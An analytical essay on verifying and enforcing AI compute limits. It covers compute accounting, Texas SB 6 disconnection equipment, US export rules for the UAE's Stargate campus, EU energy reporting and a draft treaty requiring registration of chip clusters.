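A meter may record the electricity a site draws, the chip-hours its customers use or the operations its chips perform. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of an H100), would need about 128 megawatts if the chips drew as much power as the H100s in Nvidia's DGX servers. Over 90 days it would use about 275 gigawatt-hours of electricity and provide 216 million chip-hours.

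The number of operations depends on utilization, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on real work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Electricity use is easy to measure, but it is hard to infer computation from it. A chip draws power even while waiting for data, so a reading of 275 gigawatt-hours is consistent with a wide range of amounts of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large clusters and notes that infrared images can reveal heat from undeclared data centers.

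Chip-hours are a better guide to the amount of work. Cloud companies already record how many chips of each type a customer rents, to bill customers and detect fraud. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that these companies add up each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But these records don't cover developers that own their chips, and nobody combines the records when a developer rents from several companies.

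AI laws usually set their thresholds in operations. Since the H100's counters are too easy to tamper with, regulators have to rely on calculation. The usual rule of thumb for training a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take the cluster in the example about 11 days.

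### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting checks whether a cluster's declared work adds up to its full capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities and shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues add power meters and other sensors to check the total. Combining the two approaches gives a four-step procedure.

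1. The operator declares its chips and lists every job they ran.

2. Auditors estimate the cluster's total computation from the number of chips, the time they were running and the power they drew.

3. Auditors rerun a random sample of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs were real and needed as much computation as the operator claimed.

4. Auditors subtract the confirmed work from the total. The remainder has to be too small to break the rule.

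If auditors can account for the example cluster's work to within 5%, the unexplained part is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as 5,000 of the chips could do in 90 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The unexplained 5% would be enough to train such a model in secret, and the auditors would need to get the error below about 3.2% to rule that out. A 5% error is tolerable for California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, because its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, about six times the unexplained work.

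A higher threshold is therefore easier to verify, though this advantage has little to do with how dangerous the models are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The advantage would not last long, because in a cluster of a million chips the same 5% would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the proposed threshold. Inspectors of the Rokkasho plutonium plant have a similar problem. No regulator currently does this calculation with independent data, and the EU applies its threshold using figures that developers report themselves.

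A dishonest operator can hide the most computation by misreporting utilization. If the cluster ran at 45% and the operator claimed 40%, the operator could list only genuine jobs, exaggerate their running times, and gain 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for secret work. To catch this, auditors have to know how fast each job should have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved research problem, along with predicting how much power the job should have drawn. Rerunning a job on a few trusted chips helps only partly, because much of the waiting in a large training run comes from communication among thousands of chips.

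The gaps at separate sites can also add up. Ten clusters like the one in the example would together leave 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might spread a secret training run over many groups of a few thousand chips, so governments may have to monitor fairly small data centers. Compute accounting works only at sites that auditors know about, so hidden sites have to be found by other means.

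### What power data reveal about the work

If auditors could identify the type of job from power readings, they could skip much of this accounting. In the most encouraging result, classifiers trained on records from a supercomputer at MIT recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers also used network traffic, memory traffic and processor core activity, so their accuracy is little evidence of what auditors could learn from a utility's meter, which measures only the total power entering the site.

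*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, concludes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. It found no published study that measured how often power-based classifiers raise false alarms, and no systematic test of them on operators who disguised their work.

False alarms matter because violations would probably be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 clusters are secretly training forbidden models. A classifier with a 5% error rate for both violators and innocent clusters would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 innocent clusters, so about five out of six flags would be false. Inspectors could still use the list to decide where to look more closely, but it would be poor evidence for a penalty.

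Operators also seem able to disguise their workloads. They could run pointless calculations to keep power demand steady, or use batteries to smooth out the power swings common in training. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that identifying work from power use was "likely difficult" if a government was trying to hide it. They were more hopeful if auditors could see the code briefly, because the auditors could then learn what known jobs looked like on that cluster. Reinforcement learning has since made identification harder, because much of the computation in training now resembles ordinary use of a finished model.

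Power readings are more useful for checking other records. If an operator's registry lists the example cluster as idle for two weeks while its meter reads 120 megawatts, the registry is wrong. The auditor can detect the error without a classifier, and faking the reading would require access to the utility's equipment.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Whoever controls a data center's power connection can also shut the data center down. A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6* (usually called Senate Bill 6 or SB 6), uses this control. It concerns the reliability and cost of electricity and has no provisions on AI. It works mainly through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the grid for about 90% of the state's power demand.

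The law directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set standards for customers whose new or expanded connection would bring a single site above 75 megawatts. The commission can lower that threshold. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they own or lease the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. They must also report any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand.

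The disconnection rule has no megawatt threshold. It covers customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network after December 31, 2025, except for certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a procedure, and any equipment it requires, for reducing the customer's load during "firm load shed". This is the last resort in a grid emergency, when operators black out some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing.

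Under draft ERCOT rules filed with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the transmission operator would remotely control breakers that disconnect a data center, so that the operator could carry out an instruction from ERCOT. If the data center shared a connection with a power plant, the breakers would have to isolate the data center while leaving the plant on the grid.

In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a process for studying requests to connect large loads in batches, as Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. Almost 90% of the requested load came from data centers. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), a rule that took effect on August 1 requires large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. Otherwise, many data centers could switch to backup power at once and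 destabilize the grid. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that a site that fails to stay connected could be ordered to disconnect.

The commission adopted its connection standards on September 18, after dropping a nonrefundable fee from its March proposal and giving developers more time to reach power-up milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Other procedures were still unfinished. At a workshop that month, ERCOT asked for comments on how it should order sites with backup generators to reduce their demand.

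### The exemption for older sites

A data center that connected to the Texas grid by the end of 2025 does not need the disconnection equipment. Texas transmission companies can still cut its power in an emergency, using the authority they already had to interrupt service to protect the grid. But there is no guaranteed way to shut off that one site quickly and in coordination with its owner.

The exemption could last a long time because SB 6 ties it to the date of connection. Unlike CALEA's exemption for old telephone switches, it does not end when the owner replaces equipment, so an owner could install several new generations of chips at an old site without triggering the rule. An enlarged connection would count as new under the 75-megawatt standards, but the disconnection clause does not specify how it applies to an older site that expands.

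The technical obstacle is probably small. A site that takes power at transmission voltage already needs breakers to protect it from faults, so it may lack little more than remote controls and an agreed procedure. To end the exemption, the Legislature, which next meets in regular session in January 2027, would have to impose a cost on companies that connected under the old rules. This is a weak form of lock-in because the obstacles are much more political than technical.

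New construction could also make the older sites less important. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, counts 335 data centers operating in Texas and at least 248 planned. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Developers will never build most of that, but even a tenth would equal about half the record demand, and all of that tenth would come under the new rule if it connected at transmission voltage.

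### Could the switch serve other purposes?

A breaker can cut off a site's power whether the grid is failing or the site is training a forbidden model, but the law limits when a utility may use it. SB 6 requires equipment for reducing load during an emergency, and the older authority to interrupt service requires transmission companies to treat customers alike. An order to shut down one company's data center because of the model it was training would fit neither provision. The disconnection clause does not expressly ban other uses, but a utility generally needs legal grounds to cut off a paying customer.

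The Legislature or Congress could supply those grounds without changing the hardware. A careful statute would name the official who could give the order, the evidence required and the owner's right to notice and appeal. Lawmakers who feared misuse could instead restrict the breakers to grid emergencies. A later legislature could repeal that restriction, though it would have to act openly. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any tool that both verifies compliance with a rule and enforces it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Enforcement in Texas would already involve both ERCOT and a utility, but neither has expertise in judging AI models.

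Texas has already used grid access for purposes beyond reliability. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to data center approvals until regulators had audited the projects in ERCOT's queue. Cobler reports that developers had to provide information about electricity, water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on local communities, and that Abbott wanted regulators to refuse a connection to any project that failed the audit. Some data centers had not complied with an earlier state survey of their water and power use, and the audit gave them a much stronger reason to answer.

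This is only limited evidence about the breakers, because refusing a new connection is much milder than shutting down a working site. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers, but it left many other projects untouched (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). State environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), though those permits are separate from approval to join the grid.

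Even if a regulator had legal authority to use it, the switch would be a crude way to enforce AI rules. It would shut down a site's ordinary customers along with the forbidden work, and it might not stop that work. SB 6 lets ERCOT tell a site with large backup generators either to run them or to reduce its load. Both responses relieve the grid equally, but a data center running on its own generators can keep training. An AI regulator would also need to control the generators or cut off their fuel.

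The 75-megawatt threshold is also far too high to catch every site that matters to AI rules. At the power draw of a DGX H100, 75 megawatts would run about 59,000 chips, which could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. A site of about 4 megawatts could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Both estimates leave out power for cooling, and newer chips would need less power for the same computation.

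### What remains after a policy changes

The European Union has a much lower threshold for reporting electricity use. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 Commission regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report annually on their energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, server capacity, and data traffic. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

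At DGX power levels, 500 kilowatts supports about 390 H100s, which would need two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The energy rules therefore cover nearly every civilian site in the EU that could train a model above the AI Act's threshold in under two years. But a yearly total cannot reveal a 90-day training run, and the public sees only combined figures for many sites. If the law let the EU officials who enforce the AI Act see the entries for individual sites, they could use the reports as a list of sites to examine.

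The United States briefly had a reporting requirement specific to AI. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster in the worked example, with 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations per second, would be exactly at the computing power threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

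*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed such reporting is workable. That conclusion is generous, because the duty to report ended before its permanent rules existed, though companies do know how many chips they own and could report the number cheaply. A future president could restore the duty as quickly as it ended. The government would then have to reconstruct what happened in 2025 and 2026 from the companies' archives, and some of the chips may have new owners by then.

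| | Texas SB 6 | EU energy reporting | US cluster reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 75 MW for connection standards, none for disconnection equipment | 500 kW of computing equipment | 10^20 operations per second |
| Threshold in H100s | About 59,000 | About 390 | About 100,000 |
| Main records | Planned load, right to the site, backup generators | Yearly energy and water use, server capacity | Location and computing power |
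| Who could end it | Texas Legislature | European Parliament and member governments | The president |
| What would remain | Breakers, remote controls and utility files | Meters, past reports and databases | Reports already filed |

Equipment is the most durable of these remnants because removing it costs more than leaving it in place. If Texas repealed SB 6, utilities would probably keep breakers that helped them manage the grid, and a later government could use them under a new law. Abbott, who is about to leave office, ordered the audit by directive, so his successor could drop it without the Legislature.

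SB 6 requires the commission to bar utilities from sharing a customer's disclosure about its other requests with anyone except the commission and ERCOT. It also exempts customer-specific information from public records requests. These protections encourage companies to answer honestly, since competitors cannot see their plans. But because of them, an AI regulator could need the Legislature's permission to use some of the files, even though the state already has the information.

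## Data centers built abroad and who controls them

Texas can order a utility to disconnect a data center within the state, but no American official can give that order in another country. American companies are placing large numbers of AI chips abroad. One of the biggest projects is a campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), where an Emirati company is building data centers for American chips and tenants. US export rules changed repeatedly while the first buildings were under construction, so the project gives some evidence about which obligations survive a change of policy.

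### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. Only large American cloud providers and other approved cloud companies would have access to its computing power. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of the UAE's president.

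Construction began with Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are now complete, which is 4% of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that density, the two buildings could hold about 70,000 chips, though many may not be installed yet, and the whole campus could hold 1.75 million.

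Public accounts are less clear about who owns the buildings and the chips inside them. G42 probably owns the buildings, since it is building them, but a tenant can bring its own servers. *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the first export licenses, in October 2025, covered chips that American companies would operate in the UAE and none for G42. G42 responded that it could safely own such chips as well as house them. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch.

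G42 had already built its data centers with American fears about China in mind. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that they contain only Western hardware, and that the company screens customers and visitors and bars Chinese nationals from working there. The computers are on a separate network from the cameras and cooling systems, which makes it harder to break in through a poorly secured device such as a thermostat. G42 also monitors for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model. These measures could help G42 catch a customer breaking the rules, but an outsider who suspected G42 itself would need other evidence.

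The Stargate UAE campus may be split across several sites. After war with Iran began in February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes plans to spread the later phases across the country and put some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would protect the chips but make them harder to oversee, because each additional site needs its own network taps and inspections. Underground halls would also be harder to find by satellite, although the heat they release might still be detectable.

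### Five kinds of control

An outsider who wants to check a data center abroad may need help from several parties, each with a different kind of control over it. The table shows how this control appears to be divided in Abu Dhabi.

| Control over | Who has it | What they can do | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE government | Admit or refuse inspectors, seize equipment, order a shutdown | Change the chips' firmware |
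| Building | Probably G42 | Control entry, install cameras and network taps | Read a tenant's encrypted work |
| Chips | American tenants, and G42 for the chips it buys | Replace, move or resell them | Resell them freely under US export law |
| Operation | G42 and US companies | Choose customers, keep logs, hand over records | Keep running if the host cuts the power |
| Supply | Nvidia, under US export law | Provide or withhold new chips, parts and updates | Get into the building |

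The US government has these powers only indirectly, through companies that have to obey American law, so a tenant's nationality can matter as much as the building's location. For example, the 2018 Cloud Act lets American investigators demand customer data from a US cloud company even if the data are stored abroad. They would have more difficulty getting the same records from an Emirati operator.

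Suppose American officials suspected that a customer in Abu Dhabi had trained a forbidden model. If Microsoft or Oracle ran the chips, an order from Washington might be enough to obtain the logs. To check that the logs were complete, inspectors would also have to count chips and compare power readings, which would require G42's cooperation and the UAE government's permission. The UAE could refuse even if an American company owned every chip in the building.

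The host also has financial influence over its tenants. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs an investor's money has a reason to avoid quarrels with the investor's government, even if the investor can't direct its safety policy.

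### How US rules changed during construction

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required a license to export the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies such as Germany and Japan. It would also have capped the total computing power that most other countries could import. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per country from 2025 to 2027.

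A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 16,000. The cap was therefore

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ H100s}.$$

A country could double its basic chip allowance by giving Washington suitable security assurances. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that Commerce later approved for G42 would have exceeded the UAE's basic allowance by themselves, because each has more than twice the computing power of an H100.

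American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorization to build abroad, under separate limits. They would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator would have needed an authorization too. The framework would thus have imposed security duties on owners and operators around the world, even in countries with no special deal with Washington.

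Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and two days later Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi. Older rules still required a license for the UAE, so the two governments bargained over access. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, but Commerce still took six months to approve any chips for G42.

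Dropping the framework also created an apparently unintended gap. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. For the most powerful chips, the framework had moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing rule. Once Commerce stopped enforcing that rule, exporters could argue that the older requirement had lapsed with it. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses.

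On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the subsidiaries needed licenses, but it allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator. The government had closed the gap for future sales but left most of the chips already acquired through it in use.

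Six weeks later, the UAE got its own rule. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a license. The rule gives the same permission to eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also have it, but will lose it on April 6, 2027 unless they have become US companies. Other UAE buyers, including state-owned corporations, still need a license or the bureau's approval.

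The last change, on November 19, 2026, concerned Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Since 2009, the bureau had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, 18 months after the government said it would.

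Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, or roughly half a percent of the computing power that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold. The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones. A Chinese developer might try to stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would slow down training a single model but not answering customers' questions.

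### Which obligations bind a finished site

American export controls apply when someone ships a chip, resells it, or changes who uses it or what it is used for. A chip that stays in the same rack doing the same work doesn't trigger them, so the controls constrain a finished data center less than one still waiting for chip deliveries.

The government tries to get around this with the November rule. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is mild for a company that doesn't expect to buy more American chips. The rule also treats a switch to serving Chinese customers above the threshold as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the chips arrived years earlier and have since changed hands. Morrison Foerster considers some of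 the bureau's claims about earlier data center deals open to challenge, so a court may have to decide how far back the rule applies.

A license's conditions are more specific but cover only the chips shipped under it. The November 2025 conditions could require G42 to report on its first batch, but they do not apply to chips that arrived without a license after July 2026. The government could have kept the same duties in force by writing them into the July rule as conditions for staying on the approved list, but it did not.

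Just Security concluded in July that limits on Chinese remote access to UAE data centers had disappeared along with the licenses, which was mostly right at the time. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that some restrictions survived, such as those on chips for Chinese-owned companies and on training models for Chinese military intelligence. The surviving restrictions did not cover ordinary commercial rental. The November rule probably closed much of that gap, because it applies worldwide and is in a part of the regulations that the UAE's approved companies must still obey.

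| Obligation | Its hold on chips already installed | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in an export license | Covers only chips shipped under that license | Commerce Department |
| Remote-access rule | Covers changes of use, and threatens future supply | Commerce Department, Congress or a court |
| Agreement between governments | Lasts while both sides want it to | Either government |
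| Lease or service contract | Lasts until it expires | The companies that signed it |
| Separate networks and locked halls | Remain until someone rebuilds them | The building's owner |

Of the obligations in the table, those written by Washington are the easiest to change. In less than two years, Washington moved from a worldwide licensing plan to case-by-case approvals, then to a list of favored companies in the UAE, and finally to new limits on remote access. Contracts and buildings changed much less. A security requirement built into a data center or written into a long lease may therefore outlast the license that prompted it. G42, for example, would have to pay to undo its separate networks.

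The April 2027 deadline could lead to longer-lasting US oversight of G42. If G42 became a US company with mostly American investors, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, American courts and regulators would have continuing authority over it regardless of future chip shipments. If it missed the deadline, it would have to apply to keep its status, but it would keep the chips it already had. The rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can import in the nine months before the deadline.

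### Influence through the next shipment

Washington can still influence a finished data center by controlling what it receives next. Withholding spare parts is the most obvious way to do this, but it would work slowly. At the H100 replacement rate mentioned earlier, 0.82% a year, a site with 70,000 chips would lose about 570 a year. After five years without replacements, 96% would still be working. Switches, cables and power supplies fail too, and some are harder to do without, but an operator could keep part of the site running by taking components from the rest.

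The chips would also keep running if updates were withheld, but the site would gradually lose security fixes and support for new software. That loss matters more to a company selling services to banks than to a government running a secret project. Expiring licenses or stronger remote controls in the firmware would give the United States much more power over installed chips.

Control over a data center abroad depends most on the supply of new chips. If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every nine months, a data center that received none for three years would see its share of global computing power fall by 94%. The UAE wants its campus to grow, and about 96% of the planned chips would go into buildings that do not exist yet. Even a completed 5-gigawatt campus would need roughly 290,000 new chips a year if its owners replaced each chip after six years. Overseas neoclouds also need new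 chips, which gives them a reason to accept Nvidia's demand that they use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

This influence is greatest before the chips arrive and shrinks as the host fills its buildings, so if the United States wants a lasting right to inspect the campus, it would do best to ask now. It already keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but that does not give American officials a general right to enter data centers and examine what the chips are doing. That right would require the UAE government's consent and probably new terms in the tenants' contracts. The equipment needed would cost little compared with a $30 billion cluster. Oversight of the campus is still possible, though each large delivery without an agreement makes it a little harder to obtain.

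A second supplier would weaken American influence much faster. Semafor reports that G42 has been building relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia. But all three are American, so Washington could block their exports too. Huawei would be a real alternative if it could supply enough good chips, but the UAE would risk losing its American tenants by switching.

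A threat to cut off supply may also encourage the host to look for alternatives. Other buyers may accept the threat as a condition of getting good chips if Washington uses it to stop a serious violation, but using it to win unrelated concessions gives them more reason to pay for a second supplier, even an inferior one. The long delay over G42's licenses was closer to the second case, since Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before approving sales.

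### The arguments over sovereignty and security

Emirati leaders want the UAE to own advanced computing and sell AI services abroad as part of its move away from oil. A campus of chips that only American companies can use would bring in rent and jobs but leave the important decisions to others. The Cloud Act adds to the concern because American investigators might obtain data from UAE agencies and businesses that rent from an American provider. China has similar laws, so a Chinese provider would not solve the problem.

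The UAE has also learned that foreign permission can be unreliable. The United States announced the campus in May 2025, left G42 out of the first licenses in October, approved it in November, and then for months delivered only some of the chips. A hospital or ministry that depended on those chips could not plan around such changes. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Committing that much electricity to one project gives the government good reason to want a say in who uses it.

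If G42, the UAE's national AI company, became an American company, chips would arrive more reliably, but the company would come under American law. That would be a strange outcome for a project meant to give the country more independence. Emirati officials may still accept that trade because they could keep land, electricity and government-owned chips under their own control.

The American case for exporting the chips rests partly on competition with China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the Biden administration's bet that countries like the UAE would accept conditions in return for better technology, and that this would draw them away from Chinese suppliers. G42's decision to cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 is some evidence that the bet worked. The July rule also cites the UAE's military cooperation and its own export controls.

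Critics of the July rule accept that the UAE is a useful partner but think Washington gave up the conditions for too little in return. Just Security's article argues that the change could help Chinese companies reach American chips and will make it harder for the US government to protect the weights of advanced models from theft. It also finds no new security commitments from the UAE. The risk of Chinese access has been less pressing since November, at least for large rentals that are reported. The loss of reporting from G42 remains a problem, because a government can hardly enforce a limit on Chinese customers if it doesn't know who the customers are.

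The war has weakened both sides' plans. Before it began, developers took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance would make a UAE data center less profitable than an American one. Tenants who can earn more at home will be less willing to accept Emirati terms, and the UAE may have to rely more on computing power it buys for itself.

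American politics could also reopen the deal. Just Security points to financial ties between Trump's family and Sheikh Tahnoon through a cryptocurrency company. It predicted closer scrutiny if control of Congress changed, which it did in November's elections. A new administration could revoke the July rule quickly, but it could not recall the chips.

### What public ownership changes

Europe offers a different model in JUPITER, a supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips that opened in September 2025 at a research center in Jülich, Germany. The machine belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that the European Union runs with its member countries and others. EuroHPC paid half of the roughly €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. The research center operates the machine, and the funders share the computing time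 in proportion to what they paid.

Several governments have a direct interest in knowing what JUPITER does. They can write inspection and record-keeping duties into the agreement with the research center, without first persuading a private landlord and tenant. Researchers describe their projects when they apply for time on the machine, so auditors can compare the declared work with the machine's logs. An oversight rule for such a site could start with the owners' existing rights.

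Public ownership does not remove the dependence on Nvidia. JUPITER needs American chips and firmware as much as Stargate UAE does, and its owners would face the same difficulty if Washington cut off the supply. Germany's main advantage is that American export rules, including the Diffusion Framework, have favored it.

Public ownership does not guarantee that anyone outside the government can inspect a data center. Under the July rule, the UAE's armed forces can buy advanced AI chips without a license and put them in a building they own, on land they control. That data center would be publicly owned, but its operator and inspector would answer to the same government. JUPITER is easier to oversee because its owners include several governments, none of which can quietly claim the whole machine for itself.

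## A draft treaty that would bring existing chips under monitoring

An agreement to limit AI would have to cover data centers in Abu Dhabi, Texas and China, along with small clusters that appear on no public list. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cover chips already in use, few of which have features for inspectors. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such a treaty. Many people would reject its goal, but inspectors enforcing a milder agreement would also have to find chips and check their use.

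### What the draft would limit

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but further training of those models could use no more than 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 38 times the proposed maximum.

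To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 achieves about 10^15 operations a second on real work, using low-precision arithmetic. At that speed, 16 of them would reach the banned level in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

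or about two years. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. By comparison, the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order began at about 100,000 H100s, a threshold more than 6,000 times as high.

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and give a new international body a register of the clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, its chips and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

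An appendix sets out a slower schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two timetables conflict, since the treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster and the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The appendix's timetable is more realistic, but it leaves gaps. For example, the owner of 900 H100s would not have to register them until day 100, but the chips could reach the banned level in 13 days.

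### Converting large sites and moving small clusters

A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would usually stay where it is, under the same owner. The operator would improve its physical security, and inspectors would add cameras, power meters and network devices. Inspectors would also have to stay on site permanently, because the operator could use the cluster to break the rule in three hours, between two visits.

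Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility. They would still own the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. For clusters of 1,000 to 10,000, the need to move would presumably depend on whether inspectors could secure the existing building. Governments could buy chips from reluctant owners or offer them cheap electricity, and the US Constitution might require compensation for a forced move.

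The receiving sites would need spare power. A hundred clusters of 1,000 H100s would draw about 128 megawatts, as much as one data center with 100,000 of them. Governments could meet the 100-day deadline only if they had already found or built enough empty space, because power equipment for a new site can take much longer than that to arrive.

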